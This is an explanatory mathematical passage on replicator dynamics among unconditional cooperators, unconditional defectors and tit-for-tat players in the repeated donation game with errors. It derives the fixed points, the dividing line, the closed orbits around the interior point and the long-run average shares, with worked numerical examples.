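Errors affect the payoffs only through f, p and q. In the symmetric case, TFT has p = 1 − ε and q = ε. Nowak and Sigmund (1988), in the working-paper version of *Game Dynamical Aspects of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that p = 0.95 can describe either a player who chooses at random or one who means to cooperate after every cooperation but fails 5 per cent of the time. The payoffs are the same in both cases.

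For two TFT players in an endless game without errors, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so some papers set the value by convention. *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023), for example, sets the cooperation rate of a TFT pair to 1/2 and mentions a tiny error rate as another way to avoid the problem. Symmetric errors also give a rate of 1/2, but two TFT players who start by cooperating and never make errors always cooperate.

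### The reduced matrix

When Brandt and Sigmund apply the formula with any continuation probability w and any error ratio k, the result is unwieldy, but the column rule simplifies it. They subtract each column's diagonal entry, so that every strategy earns zero against itself, and divide the whole table by c(1 − (k + 1)ε). This leaves:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
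| **AllC** | 0 | −1 | δσ |
| **AllD** | 1 | 0 | −κσ |
| **TFT** | δ | −κ | 0 |

where

δ = wε

κ = 1 − w + wkε

σ = (bθ − c) / (c(1 − θ))

θ = w(1 − (k + 1)ε)

The divisor c(1 − (k + 1)ε) is what a player saves per round by always intending to defect instead of always intending to cooperate. An entry of 1 is therefore the amount saved by switching from AllC to AllD, an entry of −1 is the same amount lost by switching from AllD to AllC, and the other entries are measured on the same scale.

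Against an AllC partner, TFT earns δ more than AllC. This advantage arises because the partner defects by mistake with probability ε, and the TFT player can respond by defecting, but only if there is another round, which happens with probability w. Without errors, δ is zero and the two strategies earn the same payoff.

TFT's disadvantage against AllD is κ = 1 − w + wkε. The term 1 − w is TFT's first-round loss, averaged over the match, and wkε is the loss from cooperating in response to a defector's accidental cooperation. With ε = 0.01 and k = 1, κ rises from 0.01 in the endless game (w = 1) to 0.109 at w = 0.9 because of the first-round loss.

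The third quantity, σ, measures how strongly TFT partners reward cooperation. Each extra cooperative move towards a TFT player costs c and returns bθ, so σ is positive if θ exceeds c/b. The factor 1/(1 − θ) = 1 + θ + θ² + … appears because two TFT players keep copying each other's errors. An AllC player does not copy a TFT partner's errors, so it cooperates more often than a TFT player would and gains δσ relative to TFT. An AllD player cooperates less often and loses κσ.

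In the endless game with symmetric errors, θ is 1 − 2ε, and δ and κ both equal ε. For b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, σ is 48 and the reduced matrix is:

| | Against AllC | Against AllD | Against TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 0 | −1 | 0.48 |
| **AllD** | 1 | 0 | −0.48 |
| **TFT** | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0 |

Multiplying these entries by c(1 − 2ε) = 0.49 gives the payoff differences in the full table. For example, AllC earns 0.48 × 0.49 = 0.2352 more than TFT does against a TFT partner, which equals 0.4852 − 0.2500.

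If errors become ten times rarer, δ falls to 0.001, but σ rises to 498, so δσ is still 0.498. As ε approaches zero, δσ tends to (b − c)/(2c), which is 0.5 here. The advantage of AllC over TFT in a TFT population does not disappear, because each error sets off proportionally more echoes as errors become rarer.

In a mixed population with shares x of AllC and y of AllD, the last row gives a TFT player a reduced payoff of ε(x − y) in the symmetric case. This is positive when AllC is more common than AllD and negative when AllC is rarer.

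## The fixed points and how they move with the cost-to-benefit ratio

In the symmetric case, where θ = 1 − 2ε, the reduced matrix gives the three strategies the following payoffs in a mixed population:

P₁ = −y + βz

P₂ = x − βz

P₃ = ε(x − y)

Here β = (bθ − c)/(2c), which is 0.48 in the running example with b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01. One unit of reduced payoff equals cθ in the original game, or 0.49 in the example.

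The three corners are always fixed points. We find the others by equating the payoffs of the two strategies present on each edge, and all three payoffs inside the triangle. As before, we assume c < bθ unless stated otherwise.

### The two edge points

On the AllC–AllD edge, AllD earns more than AllC in every mix, so there is no fixed point between the corners.

On the AllD–TFT edge, a TFT player earns ε less than a defector does against an AllD partner, because TFT returns accidental cooperation. Against a TFT partner it earns β more. The two effects balance when βz = ε(1 − z), which gives

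ẑ = ε/(β + ε) = c(1 − θ)/(θ(b − c))

In the example, 0.48z = 0.01(1 − z), so ẑ = 0.0204. On the edge, TFT takes over if its share starts above ẑ, and AllD takes over if TFT's share starts below it.

On the AllC–TFT edge, TFT earns ε more than AllC against an AllC partner, because it punishes slips, but β less against a TFT partner. These are the same two amounts with opposite signs, so the fixed point has the same TFT share ẑ, but now TFT spreads when it is rarer than ẑ and declines when it is more common. Without defectors, the population settles at about 98 per cent AllC and 2 per cent TFT.

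Every point on the AllC–TFT edge is a fixed point in the error-free game, but with errors only one remains between the corners. This point lies close to the AllC corner when the error rate ε is small, because TFT's gain from punishing accidental defections is proportional to ε, while AllC's advantage against TFT partners hardly depends on ε.

Unless two strategies tie at every mix, a contest between them under the replicator equation can end in only three ways. One strategy always wins, the two settle into a stable mix, or the starting point decides the winner (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003, *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*). The triangle has one edge of each type: AllD always beats AllC, AllC and TFT coexist, and AllD and TFT are bistable.

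### The interior fixed point

At F, the interior fixed point, AllC and AllD must earn the same. Subtracting their payoffs and using x + y = 1 − z gives

P₁ − P₂ = bθz/c − 1

The difference is zero when bθz = c, so the TFT share at F is c/(bθ).

An additional cooperative move costs c and returns bθ if the partner plays TFT, but nothing if the partner plays AllC or AllD. Since a partner plays TFT with probability z, the expected return is bθz. AllC and AllD therefore do equally well when z = c/(bθ), with AllC doing better above this threshold and AllD below it. The threshold rises with c, so more TFT players are needed to keep the two strategies equal when cooperation is more costly.

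This condition fixes z but not how the rest of the population divides between AllC and AllD. That depends on TFT's own payoff, which we can compare with the average of what AllC and AllD earn:

- Against a TFT partner, TFT earns exactly that average, as noted earlier.
- Against an AllC partner, TFT earns cθ²/2 less than the average, because it cooperates almost as often as AllC does and bears nearly the full cost.
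- Against an AllD partner, TFT earns cθ²/2 more than the average, because it rarely cooperates.

In the example, cθ²/2 is 0.2401. TFT's loss against AllC partners and its gain against AllD partners cancel only if it meets both equally often. The shares of AllC and AllD at F are therefore equal:

x = y = (1 − c/(bθ))/2

With c = 0.5, the population at F consists of 24.5 per cent AllC, 24.5 per cent AllD and 51.0 per cent TFT. In the original payoffs, each strategy's income per round comes from these partners:

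| | From AllC | From AllD | From TFT | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC** | 0.121 | −0.119 | 0.248 | 0.250 |
| **AllD** | 0.241 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.250 |
| **TFT** | 0.122 | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.250 |

All three strategies earn the same payoff, but from different partners. AllD gets almost all of its payoff from AllC. AllC loses to AllD about as much as it gains from other AllC players, so nearly all of its net payoff comes from TFT. TFT gets about half of its payoff from AllC and half from other TFT players.

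Baek and colleagues (2017) find the same interior point, and Brandt and Sigmund's general formula reduces to it when w = 1 and k = 1. It is also a fixed point of the four-strategy model in You, Kwon and colleagues' *Chaos and unpredictability in evolution of cooperation in continuous time* (2017), with the fourth strategy absent. Baek worked on both 2017 papers, so Brandt and Sigmund's earlier derivation is the more independent check.

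As errors become rarer, F approaches the point with a TFT share of c/b and equal shares of AllC and AllD, which is well inside the triangle. But the error-free game has no interior fixed point, because TFT does better than AllC whenever there are defectors. With rare errors, TFT players' losses against each other exactly offset this advantage at F.

### How the points move as cooperation gets costlier

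With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, the fixed points are at:

| c | TFT share at F | AllC share at F | AllD share at F | TFT share at both edge points (ẑ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.102 | 0.449 | 0.449 | 0.0023 |
| 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 0.0204 |
| 0.8 | 0.816 | 0.092 | 0.092 | 0.0816 |
| 0.9 | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 | 0.184 |

As c rises, F moves straight up the middle of the triangle from the base towards the TFT corner. Each increase of 0.1 in c adds 0.102 to the TFT share.

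The edge points stay near the base for most of this range and then climb steeply. Their TFT share is 0.184 at c = 0.9, 0.388 at c = 0.95 and 0.660 at c = 0.97. They climb because β, TFT's advantage over AllD against a TFT partner, shrinks towards zero, so it takes more TFT players to make up for the losses to defectors. The TFT share at F is (b − c)/(2εb) times ẑ, which is 45 times ẑ at c = 0.1 and 5 times ẑ at c = 0.9.

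The share of AllD at F falls as the cost of cooperation, c, rises. At a higher cost, AllC needs more TFT partners to match AllD's payoff. This leaves a smaller combined share for AllC and AllD, which they must split equally for TFT to earn the same payoff. The share of AllD at F therefore does not measure how profitable defection is. Nor does a higher cost make cooperation safer, because AllD takes over from any starting point with a TFT share below ẑ, and ẑ rises with c.

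When the cost-to-benefit ratio is very low, F has nearly equal shares of AllC and AllD and almost no TFT. Baek and colleagues suggest that this choice of three strategies is most meaningful at moderate ratios, where TFT is a substantial part of the population.

The error rate affects the edge points much more than it affects F. With c = 0.5, raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 increases the TFT share at F from 0.510 to 0.625 and ẑ from 0.0204 to 0.25.

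### The merger at the TFT corner

When c reaches bθ (0.98 in the example), c/(bθ) and ẑ both equal 1. F and the two edge points merge with the TFT corner, which reduces the six fixed points to three. For any higher c, the formulas give TFT shares above 1, so only the corners remain.

A rule from LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, explains why both edge points reach the corner at the same cost. It applies to reactive strategies in the endless donation game with b = 1. Let r be the residents' reciprocity and s the rate at which they cooperate with each other. For a newcomer strategy, let s′ be the rate at which its players cooperate among themselves. A rare newcomer earns more than the residents if

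(r − c)(s′ − s) > 0

More cooperative newcomers can invade if r is above c, and less cooperative ones can if r is below c. For TFT, r is θ, so AllC can invade a TFT population when c is below θ, and AllD can when c is above θ, as found earlier.

For AllC and AllD, r is zero, so the cost does not affect which strategies can invade them. When c rises above θ, the only change is therefore in which strategies can invade TFT. On the AllC–TFT edge, each strategy can invade the other while c is below θ, so they coexist in a stable mix. Above θ, only TFT can invade, so it displaces AllC. On the AllD–TFT edge, neither strategy can invade the other below θ, but AllD can invade TFT above it.

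Exactly at c = bθ, all strategies earn the same against TFT, which makes TFT an equalizer. Lesigang and colleagues show that an equalizer is always a Nash equilibrium. But a population of TFT players is not stable at this value of c. A few defectors can spread because they earn as much as TFT players do against TFT, and slightly more than TFT players do against defectors.

When the cost of cooperating exceeds bθ, AllD does better than AllC and TFT in every mixed population, because cooperating lowers a player's payoff even with a TFT partner. AllD then takes over from every starting point that includes defectors.

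With ε = 0.01, this happens only if c/b exceeds 0.98. The threshold falls to 0.9 at ε = 0.05 and 0.8 at ε = 0.1. F exists only if ε is below (1 − c/b)/2. When c/b = 0.5, this means that fewer than a quarter of moves can go wrong.

### What the eigenvalues say about each point

Close to a fixed point, the replicator equation is approximately linear, and each real eigenvalue gives the rate at which a small disturbance in a particular direction grows (if positive) or shrinks (if negative). A point with two negative eigenvalues is a sink, which attracts all nearby populations. A point with two positive eigenvalues is a source, and a point with one of each is a saddle. If the eigenvalues are a purely imaginary pair, then in the linear approximation the population circles the point without moving closer or farther away.

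Baek and colleagues calculate the eigenvalues for all six points. For c < bθ they are as follows, with the values for b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 in the third column:

| Fixed point | Eigenvalues | Example | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AllC corner** | cθ and cεθ | 0.49 and 0.0049 | Source |
| **AllD corner** | −cθ and −cεθ | −0.49 and −0.0049 | Sink |
| **TFT corner** | ±θ(bθ − c)/2 | ±0.2352 | Saddle |
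| **AllC–TFT edge point** | cθ(bθ − c)/(b − c) and −cε(bθ − c)/(b − c) | 0.4704 and −0.0048 | Saddle |
| **AllD–TFT edge point** | −cθ(bθ − c)/(b − c) and cε(bθ − c)/(b − c) | −0.4704 and 0.0048 | Saddle |
| **F** | ±ic√θ(bθ − c)/(2b) | ±0.1188i | Neutral |

At a corner, each eigenvalue is a newcomer's payoff minus the residents' payoff. In an AllD population, AllC players earn 0.49 less than the defectors, so their share halves every 1.4 units of time. TFT players earn only 0.0049 less, so their share takes 141 units to halve. The AllD corner is a sink at any positive error rate, but TFT dies out there at the rate cεθ = cε(1 − 2ε), which tends to zero as errors become rarer.

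At the TFT corner, AllC grows at the same rate at which AllD declines.

The fixed point on the AllC–TFT edge attracts populations along that edge, but only at a rate of 0.0048. If AllD players appear, their share grows at a rate of 0.4704, almost a hundred times as fast. AllC and TFT can therefore coexist stably only while AllD is absent.

At the AllD–TFT edge point, newly arrived AllC players quickly disappear, but the mix of AllD and TFT is unstable. A population slightly off the point takes about 144 time units to double that distance, so it could look settled for a long time.

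These rates also show which fixed points are Nash equilibria. At a corner or edge point, each absent strategy's payoff minus the population average is an eigenvalue. Hofbauer and Sigmund note that the point is a Nash equilibrium if none of these eigenvalues is positive. The AllD corner and the AllD–TFT edge point meet this condition, and so does F, because no strategy is absent there. Of these three, only the AllD corner is an attractor, and above c = bθ it is the only Nash equilibrium left.

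All the eigenvalues at the TFT corner, the edge points and F contain the factor bθ − c, so they shrink to zero together as the four points merge, and movement near these points slows. Beyond the merger, the TFT corner is again a saddle, but now AllD grows there and AllC declines.

### Why F neither attracts nor repels

The eigenvalues of the AllC and AllD corners differ only in sign, and so do those of the two edge points, because the payoffs have a symmetry. If we swap x and y in the three formulas at the start of this section, P₁ turns into −P₂, P₂ into −P₁ and P₃ into −P₃. Exchanging the shares of AllC and AllD therefore has the same effect as running time backwards. Baek and colleagues call this property duality.

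Every fixed point must then have a mirror image with the opposite stability. F is the only interior fixed point, so it must be its own mirror image, which is another way to see that it contains equal shares of AllC and AllD. F also cannot be an attractor, because its mirror image, which is F itself, would have to repel nearby populations. Duality alone would still allow F to be a saddle, like the TFT corner.

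To see why it is not, let d = x − y be the surplus of AllC over AllD, and let h be the amount by which the TFT share exceeds its level at F. For small deviations, the replicator equation becomes

dd/dt ≈ [θ(bθ − c)/2] · h

dh/dt ≈ −[c²(bθ − c)/(2b²)] · d

In the example, the two coefficients are 0.2352 and −0.06. When TFT's share is above its level at F, AllC earns more than AllD and gains on it. Once AllC outnumbers AllD, TFT earns less than the average and its share falls. When that share drops below its level at F, AllD gains on AllC, and once AllD outnumbers AllC, TFT recovers.

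These equations have the same form as those for a weight on a spring, with h as the position and d as the speed. The product of the two coefficients determines how fast the population cycles. In the example, the imaginary eigenvalues have size √(0.2352 × 0.06) ≈ 0.1188, so a small cycle takes 2π/0.1188, or about 53 units of time.

Small cycles are fastest when c is half of bθ and slow down as c moves away from that value. They take 144 units of time at c = 0.1, where TFT is rare and its share changes slowly, and 176 at c = 0.9, where F is approaching the merger.

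Determining whether the cycles close requires the full equations, because the terms left out of the linear approximation could make the population spiral slowly towards F or away from it.

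## Closed orbits, the separatrix and bistability

The full replicator equation has a straight dividing line and a quantity that stays constant along every path. Together, these determine whether the cycles close, both near F and far from it.

For any continuation probability w and error ratio k, the reduced matrix gives these payoffs:

P₁ = −y + δσz

P₂ = x − κσz

P₃ = δx − κy

In the symmetric case, δ and κ both equal ε, and δσ and κσ both equal β. The results on the dividing line and the closed orbits hold whenever δ, κ and σ are positive. The worked examples again use the symmetric case with b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01 unless stated otherwise.

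### The dividing line

In the average payoff P̄ = xP₁ + yP₂ + zP₃, the terms −xy and +xy cancel, because AllD gains from AllC exactly what AllC loses to AllD. What remains is

P̄ = (1 + σ)zP₃

The two edge points have the TFT share ẑ = 1/(1 + σ), so P̄ is also (z/ẑ)P₃. The equation for the TFT share becomes

dz/dt = zP₃(1 − z/ẑ)

When z equals ẑ, TFT earns exactly the average payoff, however the rest of the population divides between AllC and AllD. Its share then doesn't change, so a population that starts on the horizontal line z = ẑ stays on it.

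The population moves along the line, because inserting z = ẑ into the equation for AllD gives dy/dt = θxy, which is positive as long as AllC and AllD are both present. The line is therefore a single orbit from the AllC–TFT point to the AllD–TFT point, as Brandt and Sigmund note. In the example, AllD's share of the non-TFT players rises from 1 to 99 per cent in about 20 units of time.

Different orbits of the replicator equation cannot cross, so no population can pass from one side of the line to the other. The line is therefore a separatrix, as in the error-free game.

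AllD and AllC earn the same payoff only when TFT's share equals its value at F, and AllD earns more whenever TFT is rarer. That value is higher than ẑ, so below the line AllD always gains on AllC, and AllC dies out. TFT can grow slightly at first if AllC is common, but it cannot reach ẑ. Once AllC is almost gone, TFT earns less than AllD and disappears too. Every population that starts below the line with all three strategies present ends in universal defection.

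### A quantity that stays constant

Above the line, the outcome depends on a simple relation between the rows of the reduced matrix. Multiply AllC's row by κ and AllD's row by δ, and add them. The first entry is δ, the second is −κ, and in the third, κδσ and −δκσ cancel. The sum is TFT's row, so in every population

P₃ = κP₁ + δP₂

This identity makes the following quantity constant along every path off the line:

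V = x^(κ/θ) · y^(δ/θ) · z^(−1/θ) · (1 − z/ẑ)

To prove it, we add up the growth rates of the four factors. The growth rate of a power of x is the exponent times the growth rate of x, which is P₁ − P̄, and the same applies to y and z. From the equation for dz/dt, the last factor grows at rate −(z/ẑ)P₃, which is −P̄. The growth rate of V is therefore

(κ/θ)(P₁ − P̄) + (δ/θ)(P₂ − P̄) − (1/θ)(P₃ − P̄) − P̄

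The terms with P₁, P₂ and P₃ add up to (κP₁ + δP₂ − P₃)/θ, which is zero by the identity. The coefficients of P̄ add up to (1 − κ − δ)/θ − 1, which is also zero because κ + δ = 1 − θ. V therefore never changes.

V is negative above the line, so it is easier to work with |V|. This is zero on the left and right edges of the upper triangle because AllD or AllC is absent there, and on the bottom edge because z = ẑ. Inside the triangle, |V| has a single peak, at F.

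V stays constant as the population changes, so the population moves along a contour of this hill. For any given z between its lowest and highest values on the contour, V fixes the product x^κ · y^δ, and x + y must equal 1 − z. Two points satisfy both conditions, one with relatively more AllC and one with relatively more AllD. These points come together as z approaches either extreme, so the contour is a closed loop around F. The loop contains no fixed point, so the population travels all the way round and returns exactly to its starting mix.

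Every interior starting point above the line, except F itself, lies on such a closed orbit, so the small cycles predicted by the linear approximation also close in the full dynamics.

The exponents also explain why the error-free game has no cycles. Without errors, δ is zero, so y drops out of V, and V no longer vanishes on the AllC–TFT edge. The contours then reach that edge, where the population stops changing. When δ and κ are both positive, the contours cannot reach either edge.

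### One cycle in numbers

In the symmetric example, ẑ is exactly 1/49. Raising the absolute value of V to the power θ gives a form that is easy to calculate:

(xy)^0.01 · (49z − 1)^0.98 / z

This equals 42.92 at F and falls to zero at the edges and the dividing line. A population of 40 per cent AllC, 40 per cent AllD and 20 per cent TFT has a value of 41.36 and keeps it throughout the following cycle:

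| Time | AllC | AllD | TFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.711 | 0.250 |
| 25 | 0.003 | 0.487 | 0.510 |
| 44 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.944 |
| 63 | 0.487 | 0.003 | 0.510 |
| 78 | 0.711 | 0.039 | 0.250 |
| 88 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.200 |

At the start, there are too few TFT players to protect AllC, so AllD grows at AllC's expense. Defectors soon make up 71 per cent of the population, but by then they have few AllC players left to exploit. TFT players do better than the defectors because they cooperate with one another, so TFT spreads.

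Once TFT passes 51 per cent, AllC earns more than AllD again, but AllC is still very rare, so TFT continues to grow at the defectors' expense and reaches 94 per cent. AllC then spreads because it avoids the rounds of retaliation that errors set off between TFT players, and the TFT share falls. Once TFT is below about 60 per cent, AllC is common enough for the few remaining defectors to earn more than average, and they start to multiply. Below 51 per cent, they earn more than AllC as well.

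This cycle takes 88 units of time, compared with about 53 for the smallest cycles around F. The TFT share falls 31 percentage points below its level at F but rises 43 points above it.

### The largest orbits

The closer an orbit comes to the dividing line, the more extreme its swings are. The table lists several orbits by their lowest TFT share:

| Lowest TFT share | Highest TFT share | Lowest share of AllC and of AllD |
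|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.9997 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 0.05 | almost 1 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
| 0.021 | almost 1 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴⁸ |

The largest orbits pass close to three saddle points in turn. From near the TFT corner, the population moves along the AllC–TFT edge to the fixed point at ẑ, where about 98 per cent play AllC. It then moves just above the dividing line to the AllD–TFT point, where about 98 per cent play AllD. From there it returns to the TFT corner. It slows near each saddle because all payoff differences that affect common strategies are small there.

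Sigmund describes a similar pattern in a version of rock-paper-scissors, where long periods of near rest alternate with abrupt change. In that game the population spirals outward and the pauses keep getting longer, whereas on a closed orbit they are the same length in every cycle.

Suppose two populations start with equal shares of AllC and AllD, one with 2.0 per cent TFT and the other with 2.1 per cent. The line is at 2.04 per cent, so they start on opposite sides of it. In both populations AllD quickly displaces AllC, and after 100 units of time both consist of about 98 per cent AllD and 2 per cent TFT.

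In the first population, TFT then halves in about 800 units of time and eventually vanishes. In the second, TFT doubles in about 600 units and reaches half the population in about 750. It then makes up nearly the whole population for about 1,400 units, until AllC returns. The whole cycle takes about 3,000 units.

The second outcome depends heavily on the assumption of an infinitely large population. A population would need more than 10¹⁴⁷ members to include a single AllC player when AllC's share is at its lowest. In any real population AllC would die out, TFT would then displace the defectors, and without AllC the cycle could not restart. Even the orbit with a lowest TFT share of 0.1 needs about ten million players for AllC to survive. So only the cycles fairly close to F plausibly describe a population of ordinary size.

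### Duality between cooperation and defection

In the table of the 88-unit cycle, the last three rows repeat the first three in reverse order, with AllC and AllD exchanged. This reflects the duality of the symmetric case, in which exchanging AllC and AllD has the same effect as running time backwards. Baek and colleagues conclude that, when TFT is present, a defecting population can be viewed as a cooperating one travelling backwards in time.

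We can see why by swapping the labels of the two moves, so that every cooperation is called a defection and every defection a cooperation. AllC and AllD then trade places, but TFT stays the same because it still copies the partner's last move. The error rates also stay the same if both kinds of error are equally likely, and the first move does not matter in an endless game.

Only the payoffs change. A player who cooperates at rate s with a partner who cooperates at rate s′ earns bs′ − cs. After the relabelling, this becomes

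b(1 − s′) − c(1 − s) = (b − c) − (bs′ − cs)

Each new payoff equals b − c minus the old one. In the example, AllC earns 0.4852 against TFT and AllD earns 0.0148, which add up to b − c = 0.5. The constant b − c has no effect on the replicator equation, but the minus sign reverses every payoff difference, so a strategy that used to spread now declines at the same rate, which is the same as running time backwards.

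This also explains why Baek and colleagues found that the duality survives when they replace TFT with a strategy that does the opposite of the partner's last move. That strategy, too, stays the same when cooperation and defection are swapped.

### Closed orbits without duality

Duality offers a second way to understand the closed orbits. Gong, Gao and Cao (2018), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics for Two Interacting Populations under Environmental Feedback*, call a system reversible if some exchange reverses time and, when applied twice, restores the original. They use this property to show that periodic orbits exist in a model of two populations whose payoffs depend on a shared resource, where the eigenvalues alone don't determine whether such orbits exist.

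Here we apply the argument to a population that starts with equal shares of AllC and AllD, and follow it until the shares are equal again. The mirror image of this half-cycle, run backwards, leads from its end back to its start, so the two halves together form a closed orbit.

This argument requires κ = δ, but the proof from V does not. For w = 0.99, k = 1 and ε = 0.01, κ is 0.0199 and δ is 0.0099. AllC is about twice as common as AllD at F, so exchanging their shares no longer maps F onto itself. The orbits are still closed because both exponents in V are positive, so duality, though sufficient for closed orbits, is not necessary.

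The equality κ = δ always holds in an endless game with equal error rates, but it can also hold in a finite game. For w = 0.995 and ε = 0.01, it holds if intended defections fail about half as often as intended cooperations. TFT's loss in the first round then offsets the lower error rate for defections.

You and colleagues also argue from duality that no quantity can rise along every path, so selection among these three strategies gives evolution no overall direction. The conclusion is correct, but duality alone does not establish it. Duality also holds below the dividing line, where the ratio of AllD to AllC rises along every path. The closed orbits above the line rule out any quantity that always rises across the whole system, because when a population returns to its starting point, the quantity must return to its starting value.

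Similar symmetries appear in adaptive dynamics, a model in which the whole population uses one strategy and shifts gradually towards nearby strategies that earn more against it. Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024), in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*, studied the donation game with players who remember any fixed number of rounds. They proved that exchanging cooperation and defection along any path and reversing time also gives a path of the dynamics. *Adaptive dynamics of alternating Prisoner's Dilemma with memory N* (2026) extends this to games in which the players take turns.

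The symmetry is not universal, however. Baek and colleagues did not find it when they simulated the same three strategies in a finite population.

### How large AllD's basin is

Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) note in *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* that exact formulas for basins of attraction often cannot be found when there are many strategies, so researchers have to estimate the basins' size numerically.

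With AllC, AllD and TFT, the formula is simple. As in the error-free game, the region above the line has (1 − ẑ)² of the triangle's area, so AllD's basin makes up the remaining 1 − (1 − ẑ)². For b = 1 and ε = 0.01:

| c | ẑ | Share of the triangle that ends in AllD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0023 | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.0204 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 0.0816 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 0.184 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.388 | 62% |
| 0.97 | 0.660 | 88% |

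AllD's basin covers half the triangle at c = 0.935 and all of it once c reaches 0.98. It also grows with the error rate, from about 0.4 per cent of the triangle at ε = 0.001 to 44 per cent at ε = 0.1 when c = 0.5.

These percentages are the chances of ending in defection if every starting mix is equally likely. They are of little use for predicting what happens when a few TFT players appear in a population of defectors, because that population always starts inside AllD's basin, however small the basin is. In a population of 1,000 players, all either defectors or TFT players, at least 21 TFT players are needed to escape the basin at c = 0.5, and at least 184 at c = 0.9.

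### The apparent threshold near 0.8

Baek and colleagues also looked for the two outcomes numerically, with b = 1 and ε = 0.01. For each value of c, they computed long-run average shares from many starting mixes. Without mutation, the averages matched the shares at F from every start as long as c was below about 0.8. Above that value, some starts led to AllD instead, and Baek and colleagues described the system there as bistable.

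This seems to conflict with the formula for ẑ, according to which AllD has a basin of attraction at every c below bθ = 0.98. You et al. also found that universal defection is stable over the whole range of c at the same error rate.

The choice of starting points explains this. Baek and colleagues varied the three shares in steps of one tenth and included only mixes in which all three strategies were present. This gives 36 starting points, each with at least 10 per cent TFT. A starting point can lead to AllD only if its TFT share is below ẑ, and ẑ stays below 0.1 until c reaches 0.83, so for smaller c no starting point lies in AllD's basin. At c = 0.8, for example, the basin covers 16 per cent of the triangle but contains none of the 36 points.

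For a grid whose lowest TFT share is s, the first starts end in AllD when ẑ = s, which gives

c/b = θs / (θs + 1 − θ)

With ε = 0.01, a finer grid would therefore have moved the threshold:

| Lowest TFT share on the grid | Value of c above which some starts end in AllD |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.83 |
| 1/48 | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 |

The second row is for the step size that You and colleagues later used in their four-strategy model. The error rate also matters, since with ε = 0.001, AllD would not have shown up on the original grid until c reached 0.98.

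Two of the paths that Baek and colleagues plotted agree with this explanation. One starts from 80 per cent AllC, 10 per cent AllD and 10 per cent TFT. It ends near F at c = 0.8, where ẑ is 0.082, but near universal defection at c = 0.9, where ẑ is 0.184. The other starts with 30 per cent TFT, which is above ẑ in both cases, and ends near F both times. (These runs included a mutation rate of 0.0001, too low to move the dividing line by much.)

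When Baek and colleagues added mutation, their formulas predicted several fixed points for c above about 0.09, but their simulations again showed a second outcome only for c above 0.8. They suggested that the second outcome's basin was small compared with their grid spacing, and that a population of mostly defectors could last only if TFT was very rare. The formula for ẑ confirms this for the case without mutation. Their grid began to detect AllD's basin at c = 0.8, but the dynamics do not change there.

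### Why this is bistability only in a loose sense

A population's starting point determines whether it ends in defection or cycles forever, but only defection is an attractor. No population that starts elsewhere converges to F, so F's basin consists of F alone. The individual cycles do not attract nearby populations either.

Toupo and colleagues cite a general theorem that, whatever the payoffs, a replicator equation with three strategies cannot have an isolated cycle that attracts nearby paths. Closed orbits can occur only in continuous families like the one around F.

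After a small disturbance, a population of defectors returns to universal defection, but a cycling population stays on whatever orbit the disturbance has put it on. In the 88-unit cycle, for example, AllC's share falls to about 0.3 per cent. If a disturbance halves AllC's share at that point, the lowest TFT share in all later cycles is about 18.5 per cent instead of 20. The dynamics do not restore the old cycle, and the next disturbance may lower the minimum further or raise it again.

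Brandt and Sigmund conclude that small random shocks will carry the population into AllD's basin if they continue for long enough. Leaving that basin is harder, because selection acts against TFT below the line but does not correct drift between orbits above it. Strict bistability requires a force that pulls the population back towards F, which a small amount of mutation can supply.

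## Long-run averages

Above the dividing line, the shares of the three strategies keep cycling along closed orbits. On every orbit, their long-run averages converge to the shares at F, the interior fixed point, even though the population may rarely be near F.

### The time-average theorem

If the shares of all three strategies never fall below some positive level, the theorem implies that the average shares converge to those of F.

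The proof starts from the growth rate of AllC. The replicator equation makes it P₁ − P̄, which is also the rate at which log x changes. Adding up these changes from time 0 to time T and dividing by T gives

[log x(T) − log x(0)]/T = (average of P₁) − (average of P̄)

Since x stays between a positive minimum and 1, log x can change only by a limited amount, however long the period. After division by T, the left-hand side therefore goes to zero as T grows, and AllC's average payoff approaches the population's. The same argument applies to AllD and TFT, so all three strategies have the same long-run average payoff.

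Each strategy's payoff is a weighted sum of the shares x, y and z, so its average payoff over time equals its payoff against the average mix. The three strategies must therefore earn the same against the average mix, which makes that mix an interior fixed point. Since F is the only interior fixed point, the average mix is F.

On a closed orbit, the shares return to their starting values after each cycle. The left-hand side is then exactly zero, so the averages over one full cycle equal the shares at F.

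Sigmund (1984), in *A Survey of Replicator Equations*, credits the theorem to a 1980 paper by Schuster and colleagues. He remarks that an unstable equilibrium can be "empirically relevant as a time average" even though a population may be unable to reach it. Hofbauer and Sigmund state the theorem for systems in which every path that starts with all strategies present eventually stays at least a fixed distance from the edges. The game with AllC, AllD and TFT does not meet this condition, because some populations end in universal defection. But the proof applies to each path separately, so the theorem still holds for every closed orbit, and Brandt and Sigmund apply it this way.

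### Average shares

In the symmetric case, every population that starts above the dividing line has the long-run averages

x = y = (1 − c/(bθ))/2 and z = c/(bθ)

For the 88-unit cycle described earlier, with b = 1, c = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the exact averages are 24.5 per cent AllC, 24.5 per cent AllD and 51.0 per cent TFT. As a rough check, joining the cycle's seven tabulated points by straight lines gives 25, 25 and 49 per cent.

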